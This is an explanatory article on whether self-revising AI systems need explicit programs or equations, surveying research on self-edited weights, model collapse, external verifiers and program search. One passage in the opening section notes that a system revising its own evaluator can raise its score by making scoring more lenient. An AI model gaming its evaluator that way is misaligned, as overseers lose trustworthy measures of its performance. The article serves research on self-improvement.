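# Whether Self-Improving AI Needs Explicit Symbolic Structure

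## What does it mean for an AI system to revise itself?

An AI system revises itself when it makes a lasting change to its own weights, code, memory, training process or evaluator. Weights are the learned numbers of a neural network; they determine its behaviour, but nobody can read them as rules. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine able to design better machines could also design a better designer, which might lead to an "intelligence explosion". Programs that could revise themselves in limited ways appeared within two decades. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its own rules of thumb as Lisp code and could generate, alter and test them. It relied heavily on its user, who read the output and removed rules that had become useless. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the line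 from there to today's language-model systems through the Gödel machine, a theoretical design of 2003 that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

Those systems can easily produce many candidate changes. Deciding which ones to keep is harder, and researchers disagree about what a system needs to do this. Some think it must build explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal models, and test them against something it does not control. Others think a neural network can do the same in its weights without writing down any rules, or that the form of the model hardly matters if the test is sound.

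### What a system can change

Most of the systems in dispute are agents, which combine a trained model with a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts and tools through which the model acts. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, in which they also include memory and control logic. A self-revision replaces part of θ or Σ with something that outlasts the task. A chatbot that corrects an error three lines later has not revised itself in this sense, because it has changed only its working context, which disappears when the conversation ends.

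An AI system revises itself most literally when it edits its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weight matrices, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a limited number of trial runs. They blocked the usual training methods, so every new weight value had to come from code the model wrote. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. After that edit, fewer answers ran out of space; on one problem, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. A 9-billion-parameter model of the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5%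 to zero.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It then wrote tools that replace a range of lines or apply a list of differences, and later a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also revises agent code, using logs of an agent's benchmark runs to choose the next change.

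A stored skill is a procedure that an agent keeps for later use. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) covers skills stored as functions, written instructions, workflow graphs and learned adapters (small sets of extra weights). The web agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) turns a successful series of low-level actions into one short program. It then retries the task with the new program and adds the program to its library only if the task still succeeds.

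A system can also revise what it learns from. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to restate new text as training examples for itself. The model may also choose settings for the training run. Fine-tuning on these examples changes its weights, and its reward depends on how well the updated version performs. AI can also revise training code. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, used AI to search over configurations of learning algorithms, a larger space than human researchers can explore by hand. Robeyns and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and computing problems, whose results may speed up the training of the language model it runs on.

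The evaluator, finally, is whatever scores the system's work. Ren and colleagues describe computer-use agents that renew their data, behaviour and reward models (networks that learn to score answers or actions) from one generation to the next. The evaluator is the riskiest part to revise, because a system can raise its score by making the scoring more lenient.

These kinds of revision overlap. The model that Zweiger and colleagues trained, for example, revises its data in order to revise its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) uses one term, "self-edit", for any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself. A self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, but the paper's experiments, like those of Zweiger and colleagues, restrict it to training data and settings.

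### What makes a structure explicit

An explicit generative structure is a program, equation, causal model or set of formal rules that implies results nobody has yet observed. It differs from other representations in what a person or a machine can do with it, as a short program differs from a weight matrix.

| Operation | A short program | A weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Runs by itself on any suitable input | Does useful work only inside the rest of its network |
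| Change one part | One line changes, and a reader can often tell beforehand what will follow | One number can affect many behaviours, and the effect usually shows only in a trial run |
| Combine it | One program calls another through stated inputs and outputs | Two matrices can be multiplied or averaged, with no guarantee that the abilities of their networks survive |
| Derive unseen consequences | The steps give a definite answer far outside the data, and anyone can trace it | The network gives an answer for new inputs, but the rule behind it, if there is one, stays hidden |
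| Check it | Tests can refute it, and for some programs a proof covers every input | Tests on samples can refute it; proofs about large networks are rarely within reach |

The second row needs a qualification, because a system can change one part of a network on purpose. In another task, Fan and colleagues took a copy of their 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It located the matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows. The copy then solved 33% of the mathematics problems and regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. One of the model's tools even has the form of an equation. It replaces a matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, which weakens by a fraction α whatever the matrix contributes along a chosen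 direction u. But the model had to run the network on practice problems to learn what its edits did, whereas someone reading a three-line program can usually work out the effect of an edit on paper.

### Revising a rule and revising a table

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate the difference with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. One model is a rule that starts at 2 and adds two each time. It fits the four numbers and predicts that the fifth will be 10. That prediction may be wrong, since infinitely many other programs produce the same first four numbers but differ afterwards. The alternative is a frequency table that gives each observed number a share of one quarter. The table describes the same data perfectly but doesn't predict what comes next.

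Suppose the fifth number is 11. The rule has failed at an identifiable place, the last step, which should have been three. Several repairs are possible. One keeps "add two" but makes every fourth step a three, so the sixth number is 13. Another replaces the rule with the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)/24, where n is the position in the sequence, which gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 11 and then 17. A third keeps the rule and treats the 11 as a misreading, so the sixth number is 12. Barring another misreading, the next observation will eliminate at least two of the three.

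The table can accommodate 11 by adding a fifth entry and lowering each existing share from a quarter to a fifth. The old table gave 11 a probability of zero, so the new number did count against it, but 10 would have counted against it equally. Reserving a little probability equally for every unseen number would make the error less severe, but still the same for 10 and 11. In both cases, the error doesn't indicate what to repair.

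A language model is much richer than such a table. It may well continue the sequence with 10, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a network can learn the underlying law internally. They also ask that the system be able to access the law well enough to draw consequences from it, alter it and test it.

### Must the structure sit in a symbolic module?

Zenil and colleagues call that capacity symbolic model synthesis, and define it as "the construction, manipulation and testing of explicit generative structures". This definition specifies what a system does and leaves open what it consists of. A neural network therefore meets it by building executable models, testing them with tools and revising them after failed predictions, even if the network has no separate symbolic part. A symbolic module that only reformats a network's own assertions, with no independent check, does not meet it.

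On a stronger view, self-revision requires a separate module for explicit rules. The appeal is that people and other programs can inspect a program written in a known language, whereas they have to infer a rule inside a network's weights from its behaviour. On this view, a network that has learned addition perfectly still lacks something, because no outsider can take the rule out, edit it and put it back.

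The view at the other extreme is that reliable self-revision needs no explicit structure. Ren and colleagues describe networks from as far back as the early 1990s that receive errors or rewards as inputs and learn to modify their own weights in response. These networks revise themselves by adjusting continuous numerical values, and nobody has to write down a rule.

The functional definition is broad, so some results are hard to classify. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a model wrote Python, traced a fault to one weight matrix and compared its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. This looks much like constructing and testing an explicit hypothesis, but the edited matrix is as unreadable as the original. Advocates of explicit structure can cite the process in support of their view, while sceptics can cite the unreadable matrix against it. If every successful network is found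 on inspection to have performed model synthesis, requiring model synthesis no longer rules anything out.

### Closed and open loops

Zenil and colleagues distinguish three loops in which a system might repeatedly revise itself. In a closed loop, the training data, targets and judgements all come from the model in training, and each successor learns mainly to reproduce its predecessor's output. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a verifier, such as a rule set, benchmark or measurement, determines what is kept. A verifier is anything that can reject a candidate revision. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system constructs an explicit hypothesis, derives consequences that were not in its data, and uses observation or formal checking to choose among rivals. A minimal example is using a sixth number to choose among the repaired rules for 2, 4,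 6, 8, 11.

A loop can be open even when the system generates all its own data. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself, but the rules still determine which moves are legal and when a king is checkmated, and no change to the network's weights can change who won a game. The loop would be closed if the network also declared the winner without reference to the rules. A theorem-proving system's loop is also open if a sound proof checker can reject its proofs, as is the loop of a system that rewrites programs for speed if a clock measures the result.

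The amount of human involvement is therefore a poor guide to how open a system is to correction. A laboratory system that reads its own instruments could run unattended for months and remain open to correction, while a large stock of human writing corrects a model very little if the model already represents what is in it. The hard case, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, is a system whose evaluator also has to improve. A chess-playing system never needs a better definition of checkmate, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process may have to decide what to measure and build the test itself.

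### Two claims that travel together

This debate involves two separate claims. The representation claim is that reliable self-revision needs explicit generative structure. The testing claim is that it needs a test whose outcome the system does not determine. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, but writers often offer evidence for one as evidence for the other. A mechanism-seeking loop has both the structure and the test, so its successes provide little evidence about which of them was responsible.

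An experiment by Zenil and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Several learning loops tried to recover 48 simple hidden programs, each of which generates a string of bits. The loops started with the first eight bits and ran for 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the candidate program that currently looked best supplied the next piece of evidence. In another loop, the hidden program supplied a true bit from a random position. By the end, the closed loop predicted the rest of the string with 53.8% accuracy, close to guessing, while the other loop reached 99.0%. This is good support for the testing claim, at least in a setting this small. It cannot support the representation claim, because both loops worked with explicit programs, including the one that learned almost nothing.

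Chess self-play also supports the testing claim. Within its narrow domain, it is some evidence against the representation claim, because the network improves without writing down a theory of chess. A defender of the representation claim can reply that the code enforcing the rules is an explicit structure supplied by programmers. Isolating the effect of representation would require giving two systems the same data, computing power and verifier, letting one write programs while the other only adjusts its weights, and comparing how reliably they improve.

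Zenil and colleagues say a system would count against their thesis if it only matched distributions and still showed sustained, externally verified improvement across changing domains, "without functionally equivalent mechanism construction or independent evaluation". On the natural reading, such a system must lack both mechanism construction and independent evaluation. That excludes a system with a sound test but no explicit structure, which is the case on which the two claims disagree.

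## Can a system improve by learning only from its own outputs?

In the simplest closed loop, a language model writes text, its developers train a successor on that text, and the successor writes the text for the next round. Whether the later models are better depends on what the training rewards.

### What training on generated text rewards

Language models learn through likelihood training, which adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the next symbol in its data. The penalty, called the log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came. Let Q(x) be the probability that the current model produces a text x, and R(x) the probability that its successor gives to the same text. Averaged over texts drawn from Q, the successor's loss is

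−Σ Q(x) log R(x) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) + Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the current model's text is and does not depend on the successor. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the current model. Zenil and colleagues base their case against pure self-training on this identity.

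Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the model assigns heads a probability of 80%, so about 80% of the tosses it generates are heads. On this data, a successor that also assigns 80% has an average loss of 0.722 bits per toss, while one that assigns the true figure of 60% has a loss of 0.854 bits. Training therefore penalises the correct model by 0.132 bits, which is the KL term. Longer training or more computing power only brings the successor closer to the incorrect 80% figure.

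The identity assumes that the successor can represent Q exactly, that it sees unlimited text, that training finds the optimum, and that nobody selects or alters the text. If developers discard the worst half of the text, the successor learns the distribution of the better half instead of Q. A reward has a similar effect, because it gives some outputs more weight than others. A tool such as a calculator adds results that the model might not have produced alone. In all these cases, the training text can be better than the model's usual output, and the successor then improves on the model by copying it.

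Training on a limited number of generated tosses also moves the successor away from Q, but not systematically towards the truth. Its estimate may end up at 79% or 81%, with about equal probability.

### How much outside data is enough?

The most obvious remedy is to mix some outside data into every round. Let P be the true distribution and a(t) the share of outside data in round t. In the simplest model, the successor learns the mixture exactly:

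Q(t+1) = a(t)P + (1 − a(t))Q(t).

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q(t+1) − P = (1 − a(t))(Q(t) − P), so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a(t). If the share a(t) stays at 5%, less than 1% of the starting error remains after 100 rounds.

The share can also shrink over time, as it would if a system relied more and more on its own output. If a(t) = 1/(t+2), the shares starting from t = 0 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the error is multiplied by 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. After t rounds, 1/(t+1) of the error is left. If instead a(t) = 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product after t rounds is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), so more than half of the error always remains.

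| Rounds completed | Latest share, a(t) = 1/(t+2) | Error left | Latest share, a(t) = 1/(t+2)² | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |

The share of outside data goes to zero in both cases, but the error goes to zero only when the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, because their sum grows without limit. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65, so some of the starting error remains. As long as no round uses only outside data, the starting error vanishes exactly when the shares add up to infinity.

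### How small samples lose variety

A real successor learns from a finite sample, and sampling alone tends to reduce diversity. Diversity here means the chance that two random draws from a model differ, which is 1 − Σq² for outcomes with probabilities q. Suppose each generation draws N examples from the previous model and uses their frequencies as its new probabilities. Two draws from the new model are then two random picks from those N examples, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same example and cannot differ. Otherwise, they differ as often as two draws from the previous model would. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation. With ten samples per generation, about 35% remains after ten generations (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With a thousand samples, 99% remains after ten generations, and losing half takes about 700.

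Rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 90% chance of being absent from the first ten samples, and once it is gone, no later generation can bring it back. Its average share across runs still stays at 1%, because it spreads in a few of them. If the sample size N stays fixed, every run eventually produces only one outcome. An outcome that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of being the one that remains, whether or not it is true or useful.

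*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, made this kind of failure widely known when it appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The term "model collapse" now covers several kinds of decay across generations of models that train on one another's output. Also in 2024, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, examined what happens when developers keep the old data, real and synthetic, and add each new batch to it.

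The resampling model suggests why this should help. Start with a pool of ten real examples. Each generation learns the frequencies in the pool and adds ten new examples. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its sampling errors matter less. The loss factor in generation t is 1 − 1/(10(t+1)²) instead of 1 − 1/10. About 95% of the pool's diversity is left after ten generations, and about 94% remains however long the loop runs.

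Zenil and colleagues, summarising the later literature, report that replacing the data can lose rare events, amplify distortions and change how performance scales. Accumulating data, replaying old data or correcting new data can have very different results, so the percentage of synthetic text in a training set is not enough to predict what will happen. Accumulation only prevents decay and does not add facts about the world. After a thousand generations, a pool that started with ten real examples still contains only the facts in those ten.

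### The claim that Zenil and colleagues withdrew

Zenil and colleagues made a stronger claim in the first version of their paper, from January 2026. They assumed that an intelligence explosion requires the share of outside data to tend to zero, and argued that any such system must drift and degrade. They called a share above zero "not a temporary bootstrap but a permanent necessity". They reasoned that when a(t) is close to zero, each model's average nearly equals the previous model's average plus a random error, so the sequence of averages wanders like a random walk.

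But corrections towards the truth can add up without limit even if they get weaker each round, as they do under the 1/(t+2) schedule. The revised version uses that schedule as a counterexample, with a training set that grows to (t+2)² examples in round t. Its error formula implies that the expected squared error after t rounds is at most (x₀ + t)/(t+1)², where x₀ is the starting value, which goes to zero as t grows. The share of outside data falls, but the expected number of outside examples rises, from two out of four in the first round to 100 out of 10,000 in the ninety-ninth.

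The January claim was wrong in general, but it holds when the training set stays the same size. A shrinking share of outside data then means fewer outside examples, eventually less than one per generation, and sampling removes variety faster than those examples can restore it.

The revised paper also withdraws a claim about the data-processing inequality, the theorem that nothing computed from data alone can carry more information about the outside world than the data did. The first version claimed that a search favouring short programs escapes this limit because the preference for simplicity supplies extra information. The revised version states that the limit holds for every method and that a simple program can be wrong.

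A closed system might still become more capable by working out the consequences of the data it already has, even though it learns no new facts about the world. For example, the number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, but someone still has to find them.

Another argument from January directly concerns symbolic structure. Weights can drift by tiny amounts, whereas a program can only change into a different program. A system that favours short programs would therefore keep the right one even as outside data vanished, provided the reality behind the data was simple. An experiment in the revised version comes close to testing this.

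### Three loops on the same hidden rules

In the experiment with 48 hidden programs, eight starting bits and 14 rounds, Zenil and colleagues drew the targets from a set of 11,250 simple rules in four families, such as repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier bits. Besides the closed loop and the loop that received true bits at random positions, they ran a third that selected which true bit to receive, choosing the one on which its leading candidate programs were most evenly split.

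| Loop | Source of each new bit | Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation | Rules recovered | Mean rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The candidate that currently looks best | 53.8% | 2.1% (1 of 48) | 14.69 |
| Random checks | The hidden rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 7.25 |
| Chosen checks | The hidden rule, at the most disputed position | 100% | 100% (48 of 48) | 5.04 |

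The averages in the last column count a rule that a loop never found as 15 rounds.

The closed loop failed because a bit generated by the leading program always agrees with that program. Such a bit can never count against the leading program, but it can eliminate rivals, including the true rule. In all three conditions and throughout the experiment, every program that a loop held agreed perfectly with the evidence the loop had accepted. Monitoring only that agreement would therefore not have distinguished the loop that was learning from the one that wasn't.

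The January argument was right that programs do not drift, but in the closed loop they nearly always stayed on the wrong rule. Eight bits have only 256 possible values, so on average at least 44 of the 11,250 rules share any given eight-bit start. Telling 44 rules apart takes five or six well-chosen yes-or-no answers, and the loop with chosen checks needed about five. Preferring short programs could not replace those answers.

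All three loops used explicit programs, so the gap between the closed loop and the others supports only the testing claim. The advantage of chosen over random checks comes closer to showing that explicit structure is useful, because the system chose informative checks by comparing the predictions of several rival programs. But a group of neural networks can also make conflicting predictions about the next bit, and the experiment included no such group. The conditions also favored the checked loops, since the true rule was always among the candidates and the check never gave a wrong answer. Zenil and colleagues say that loops with misleading preferences among programs and imperfect verifiers still need testing. In a separate experiment on representation, they held the evidence fixed and widened the search over programs.

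### When checking is easier than generating

A model might improve without outside data if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al.) studies this difference, called the generation-verification gap. To exploit it, a model generates many answers, scores them itself and trains only on those with high scores.

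Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly and filters its answers with its own check, which accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the training set is right. A successor that copied this set exactly would improve from 40% to 64% without any new outside data. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, here 8/3. If the two rates are equal, filtering doesn't improve accuracy.

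The next round depends on what kind of mistakes the check makes. If its errors are random each time, accuracy rises again, to about 83%. But if the model accepts wrong answers because of the same misconceptions that produced them, the 18 that got through will get through every time, and accuracy will stay at 64%. The gap can therefore improve the model, but misconceptions that affect both its answers and its checks limit how much.

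Some indirect evidence suggests that models share errors. Zenil and colleagues measured how 26 language models from five families predict simple sequences of digits, and isolated the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. The average correlation in this part was 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. If this part reflects characteristic errors, a model would be a poor judge of others in its family and only a partly independent judge of models from other families. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the result of another, and they warn that their fitting method may have created some of the correlation. The January version of their paper similarly argued that a group of models learning from one another's output loses variety more slowly than a single model would,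 but keeps the errors its members share.

Checking outputs with a real calculation or by running a program would open the loop, as it does for systems that train their own weights on checked tasks.

Yang reports a different kind of gain, in pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from a large body of general text. Given a fixed amount of human data, a model improved its basic capabilities by training on synthetic text it had generated, without learning from any ready-made instruction-tuned model. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, since human writing may contain more than a model extracts from it the first time. The result is evidence that a model can learn more from a fixed stock of outside data than it does in ordinary training, but not that the gains could continue indefinitely.

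### Building hard answers from easy ones

A model that cannot solve a hard problem may still be able to solve its parts. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, based a training loop on this idea. A decomposition splits each hard problem into simpler ones, the current model answers them, and a combining rule joins the answers into a label for the whole problem. A filter may remove suspicious labels, but it does not use the correct answers. The model trains on the remaining labels until it can answer the hard problems directly, and the next round uses harder ones.

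The controlled experiments used small networks with 14.2 million parameters, each first trained on easy problems. One task was to find a route through a grid of rooms. The combining rule joined the model's routes through smaller grids by adding the moves through the corridors between those grids. The problems grew from one room to 13 over 12 rounds. Another task was addition, which started with numbers of three to seven digits and reached 23 digits. The last task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the strings grew from at most ten symbols to 83.

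In all three tasks the models learned to solve problems well beyond their initial range. As a control, Shin and colleagues ran the same schedules with the model's own direct answer to each hard problem as the label. On addition and grid navigation this produced little or no improvement, as expected from the log-loss identity. Composed labels avoid this difficulty because they combine the model's answers to the parts of a problem, which are more reliable than its direct answer to the whole. The successor therefore doesn't simply copy the model's distribution of direct answers.

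The method depends on accurate answers to the parts. In grid navigation, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on grids of two to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% reached 19.4%. Much of this difference arises because errors compound. If a route through 13 rooms combined 13 independent answers, the stronger model would get all of them right 92% of the time and the weaker model 5% of the time.

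Combining correct partial answers can still produce a wrong answer if the combining rule is wrong. For addition, the rule splits the numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 33 and 77 give 3377. But for 1160 + 2245, the rule ignores the carry between blocks and joins 33 and 105 into 33105 instead of giving 3405. Without a filter, performance improved at first and then deteriorated. Shin and colleagues restored progress by rejecting every problem with a carry between blocks. The trained model could even solve test problems with such carries, possibly because it had learned to carry within blocks.

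Filtering did not fix the failure on the longest-run task. The rule misses runs that cross the point where two strings meet. For example, 01111 followed by 11200 contains six ones in a row, but the rule gives four. A filter can remove these wrong labels but cannot add correct ones, so the training data contains no correctly labeled string whose longest run exceeds the longest run in either part. Although average scores were high, accuracy fell almost to zero, with or without the filter, when a boundary-crossing run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

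Shin and colleagues found similar strengths and weaknesses in more realistic tasks. In one, a model wrote chains of text-processing commands from a description of each step. In another, it answered questions that require two facts in sequence, such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. Composed labels were more accurate than direct ones, and training on them helped even with chains longer than those in the training data. It helped less with commands that had never appeared in a training chain. Brief training on composed labels before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, also helped on problems where the model would otherwise rarely have succeeded.

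These results count somewhat against the testing claim, because the models improved even though the loop never compared a label with the correct answer. But the researchers supplied the decomposition, the combining rule and, for addition, the filter that marks where the rule fails. The rule for joining block sums is a short program, and so an explicit generative structure. Outside knowledge entered the loop through that rule, whereas Zenil and colleagues had supplied it as true bits. Their closed loop also had explicit programs and no outside check, but it had to guess its programs from eight bits and made almost no progress. A system that had to invent its own method for adding long numbers would need some way to find out that 33105 is wrong.

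## Does searching over programs find rules that prediction misses?

A system that had to invent its own rule for adding long numbers could search for it among short programs. Many programs would fit its examples, so it would need a way to rank them before testing any. Algorithmic probability, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives shorter programs more weight.

Programs can capture regularities that counting symbols misses. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, so a predictor that relies on frequencies and repeated passages does no better on them than guessing. But a short program can compute any number of them. Most data don't follow such a simple rule, and experiments are needed to find out how much program search helps there.

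### How program length becomes probability

Imagine a computer that reads its program as a string of zeros and ones, and suppose, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) does, that the bits are random. A particular program p of length |p| then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), which makes a 10-bit program 1,024 times as likely as a 20-bit one. The algorithmic probability of an output x adds up the chances of all the programs that produce it:

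m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that output x.

For prediction, a program counts if its output merely begins with x. M(x) is the larger sum that results. The weight for y coming next is M(xy)/M(x), where xy is x followed by y. The weights of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because some programs print x and nothing more.

Solomonoff induction predicts using these weights. It discards programs that contradict the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest. If the shortest program that produces the data is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N wrong predictions, no matter how long the data continue, according to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, this is because the total weight starts at one or less, each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, and the true program's weight of 2^(−N)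 is never removed.

No computer can carry out the full method, since some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them all. Practical versions limit the length of programs to L bits and their running time to T steps:

M_{L,T}(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over programs of at most L bits whose output begins with x within T steps.

Raising either limit can only add programs, so the bounded sum approaches M(x) from below, but nobody can compute how far below M(x) it is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger negative result by Sterkenburg (2018), which is that no computable approximation can have any of the full method's optimality properties. This result applies to both bounded program search and neural networks.

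Zenil and colleagues define a small language for sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which a program takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits for each digit it must specify, plus a few bits for its type and period. Suppose the data so far are 0, 1, 0, and consider only three of the programs that fit, which are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit | Share of the prediction |
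|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 6.17 bits | 1/72 | 1 | 78.3% |
| Repeat 010 | 8.34 bits | 1/324 | 0 | 17.4% |
| Repeat 0102 | 10.34 bits | 1/1,296 | 2 | 4.3% |

The weights are in the ratio 18 to 4 to 1. A mixture that ignored length would give each digit one third. With a limit of 8 bits, the search has only "repeat 01" and predicts 1 with certainty. If the next digit is 0, "repeat 010" gets all the weight, but a search that stops at 8 bits has no program left.

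### Why more search helps without adding information

Raising the limit from 8 to 9 bits adds "repeat 010" to the candidate programs, although the data are the same three digits. The data-processing inequality implies that this can't add information about whatever produced the digits, but it doesn't determine how much of the information in them a learner with limited time can extract.

Zenil and colleagues separate the two with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. The position of the 1 is equally likely to be any of n places. The whole list determines the position, but a learner with time to inspect only b places gains, on average,

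log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

Finding the single 1 in a list of 16 places provides 4 bits of information. A learner that inspects 8 places finds the 1 half the time and gains all 4 bits. Otherwise, 8 places remain and it has gained 1 bit, so it gains 2.5 bits on average. After 15 inspections, it always knows where the 1 is, even though the list has not changed.

In a search over programs, the data may not determine which program is right. For example, "repeat 01" and "repeat 010" both begin with 0, 1, 0, so no amount of computing can show which one produced those digits. Preferring the shorter program is an assumption about what the world is like, and only the next digit can test it.

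### Sixteen bits to learn from and 64 to predict

To measure what search adds, Zenil and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and enlarged the set of available programs. They chose 48 targets, 12 from each of the four families, from the 11,250 rules in their closed-loop experiment. Other rules also fitted each target's opening bits. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. The researchers raised the limit on program length from 4 to 26 bits.

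Four predictors averaged over the rules that fitted the 16 bits. One gave them equal weight, one weighted them by program length, and two used other simplicity scores from the software packages pyBDM and pyCDM. The other three had no list of rules. The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) predictor counted what had followed each pattern of eight bits. Context-tree weighting combined predictions from patterns of different lengths, up to eight bits. The last was a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained for 450 steps on the 16 bits alone. The table gives the results at the 26-bit limit.

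| Predictor | Accuracy on 64 bits | Next-bit log-loss | Targets recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.748 | 0.700 | 8 of 48 |
| pyCDM score | 0.717 | 3.187 | 18 of 48 |
| Program length | 0.654 | 1.805 | 5 of 48 |
| pyBDM score | 0.643 | 5.997 | 13 of 48 |
| KT | 0.571 | 0.998 | 6 of 48 |
| Transformer | 0.544 | 6.890 | 0 of 48 |
| Context-tree weighting | 0.538 | 0.814 | 1 of 48 |

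All four program searches extrapolated better than the Transformer, which scored close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Zenil and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the last two rows, where context-tree weighting was far better at coding the next bit but no better at continuing the string. A predictor can therefore do well at short range without having found the rule.

That is true in general, but the Transformer is easy to beat. A predictor that gave every bit a probability of 50% would have a log-loss of 1 in bits, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The Transformer's loss of 6.89 is far worse on either scale and means that it was often confident and wrong, as one would expect after 450 passes over 16 bits. Context-tree weighting did about as well as guessing on both tasks. The equal-weight mixture had both the lowest log-loss and the best extrapolation of all seven.

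The design also favoured program search because every target came from the list of candidates. A program searcher only had to eliminate wrong rules from a list that contained the right one, while the Transformer had to learn what rules were possible from 16 bits. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of knowing which rules are possible from the effect of representing them as programs. Separating them would require a network trained on strings from many of the 11,250 rules before it sees the 16 bits, which the experiment did not include. In theory, such a network could learn to predict much as the mixture does.

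Length weighting also did badly. It scored 0.654 against 0.748 for equal weighting, with 95% intervals that do not overlap, and it recovered one target fewer than KT, which has no rules. This may be because of how the targets were chosen. Length weighting would be the best possible choice on average if rules occurred with probability 2^(−length), but the researchers took equal numbers from each family, which gave short programs no such advantage. Zenil and colleagues accept that the result supports access to an explicit class of rules but does not show that any one measure of simplicity is best. A preference for simple explanations can also make a self-revising system's predictions worse when it does not match how the data arose.

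### What 26 language models did with strings of digits

Results from the small Transformer are weak evidence about large language models. Zenil and colleagues therefore tested the 26 models whose shared errors they had compared, which range from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The benchmark was a class of 177,591 programs in the three-digit language of the worked example. The class contains constants, repeating blocks of two to five digits, and rules that compute each digit from the previous one or two. It is small enough for a computer to calculate the length-weighted mixture exactly.

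The main test compares each model with a version of KT that predicts a digit only from how often it has appeared so far. If a mixture gives KT a weight of 10% and spreads the rest over the programs, it assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT does. Its total log-loss can therefore exceed KT's by at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Measured on each language model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model's log-loss exceeded KT's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128. Giving every digit a probability of one third produces a log-loss of 38 bits over 24 digits, so this method could never exceed KT's log-loss by more than that.

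Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the bound leveled off about 7 to 13 bits behind KT. A mixture that gave KT a smaller weight would do the same. Three other models kept falling further behind. Zenil and colleagues conclude that no model stays within the reference mixture's limit of 3.32 bits, though over the length tested some stay within a looser limit and others don't stay within any.

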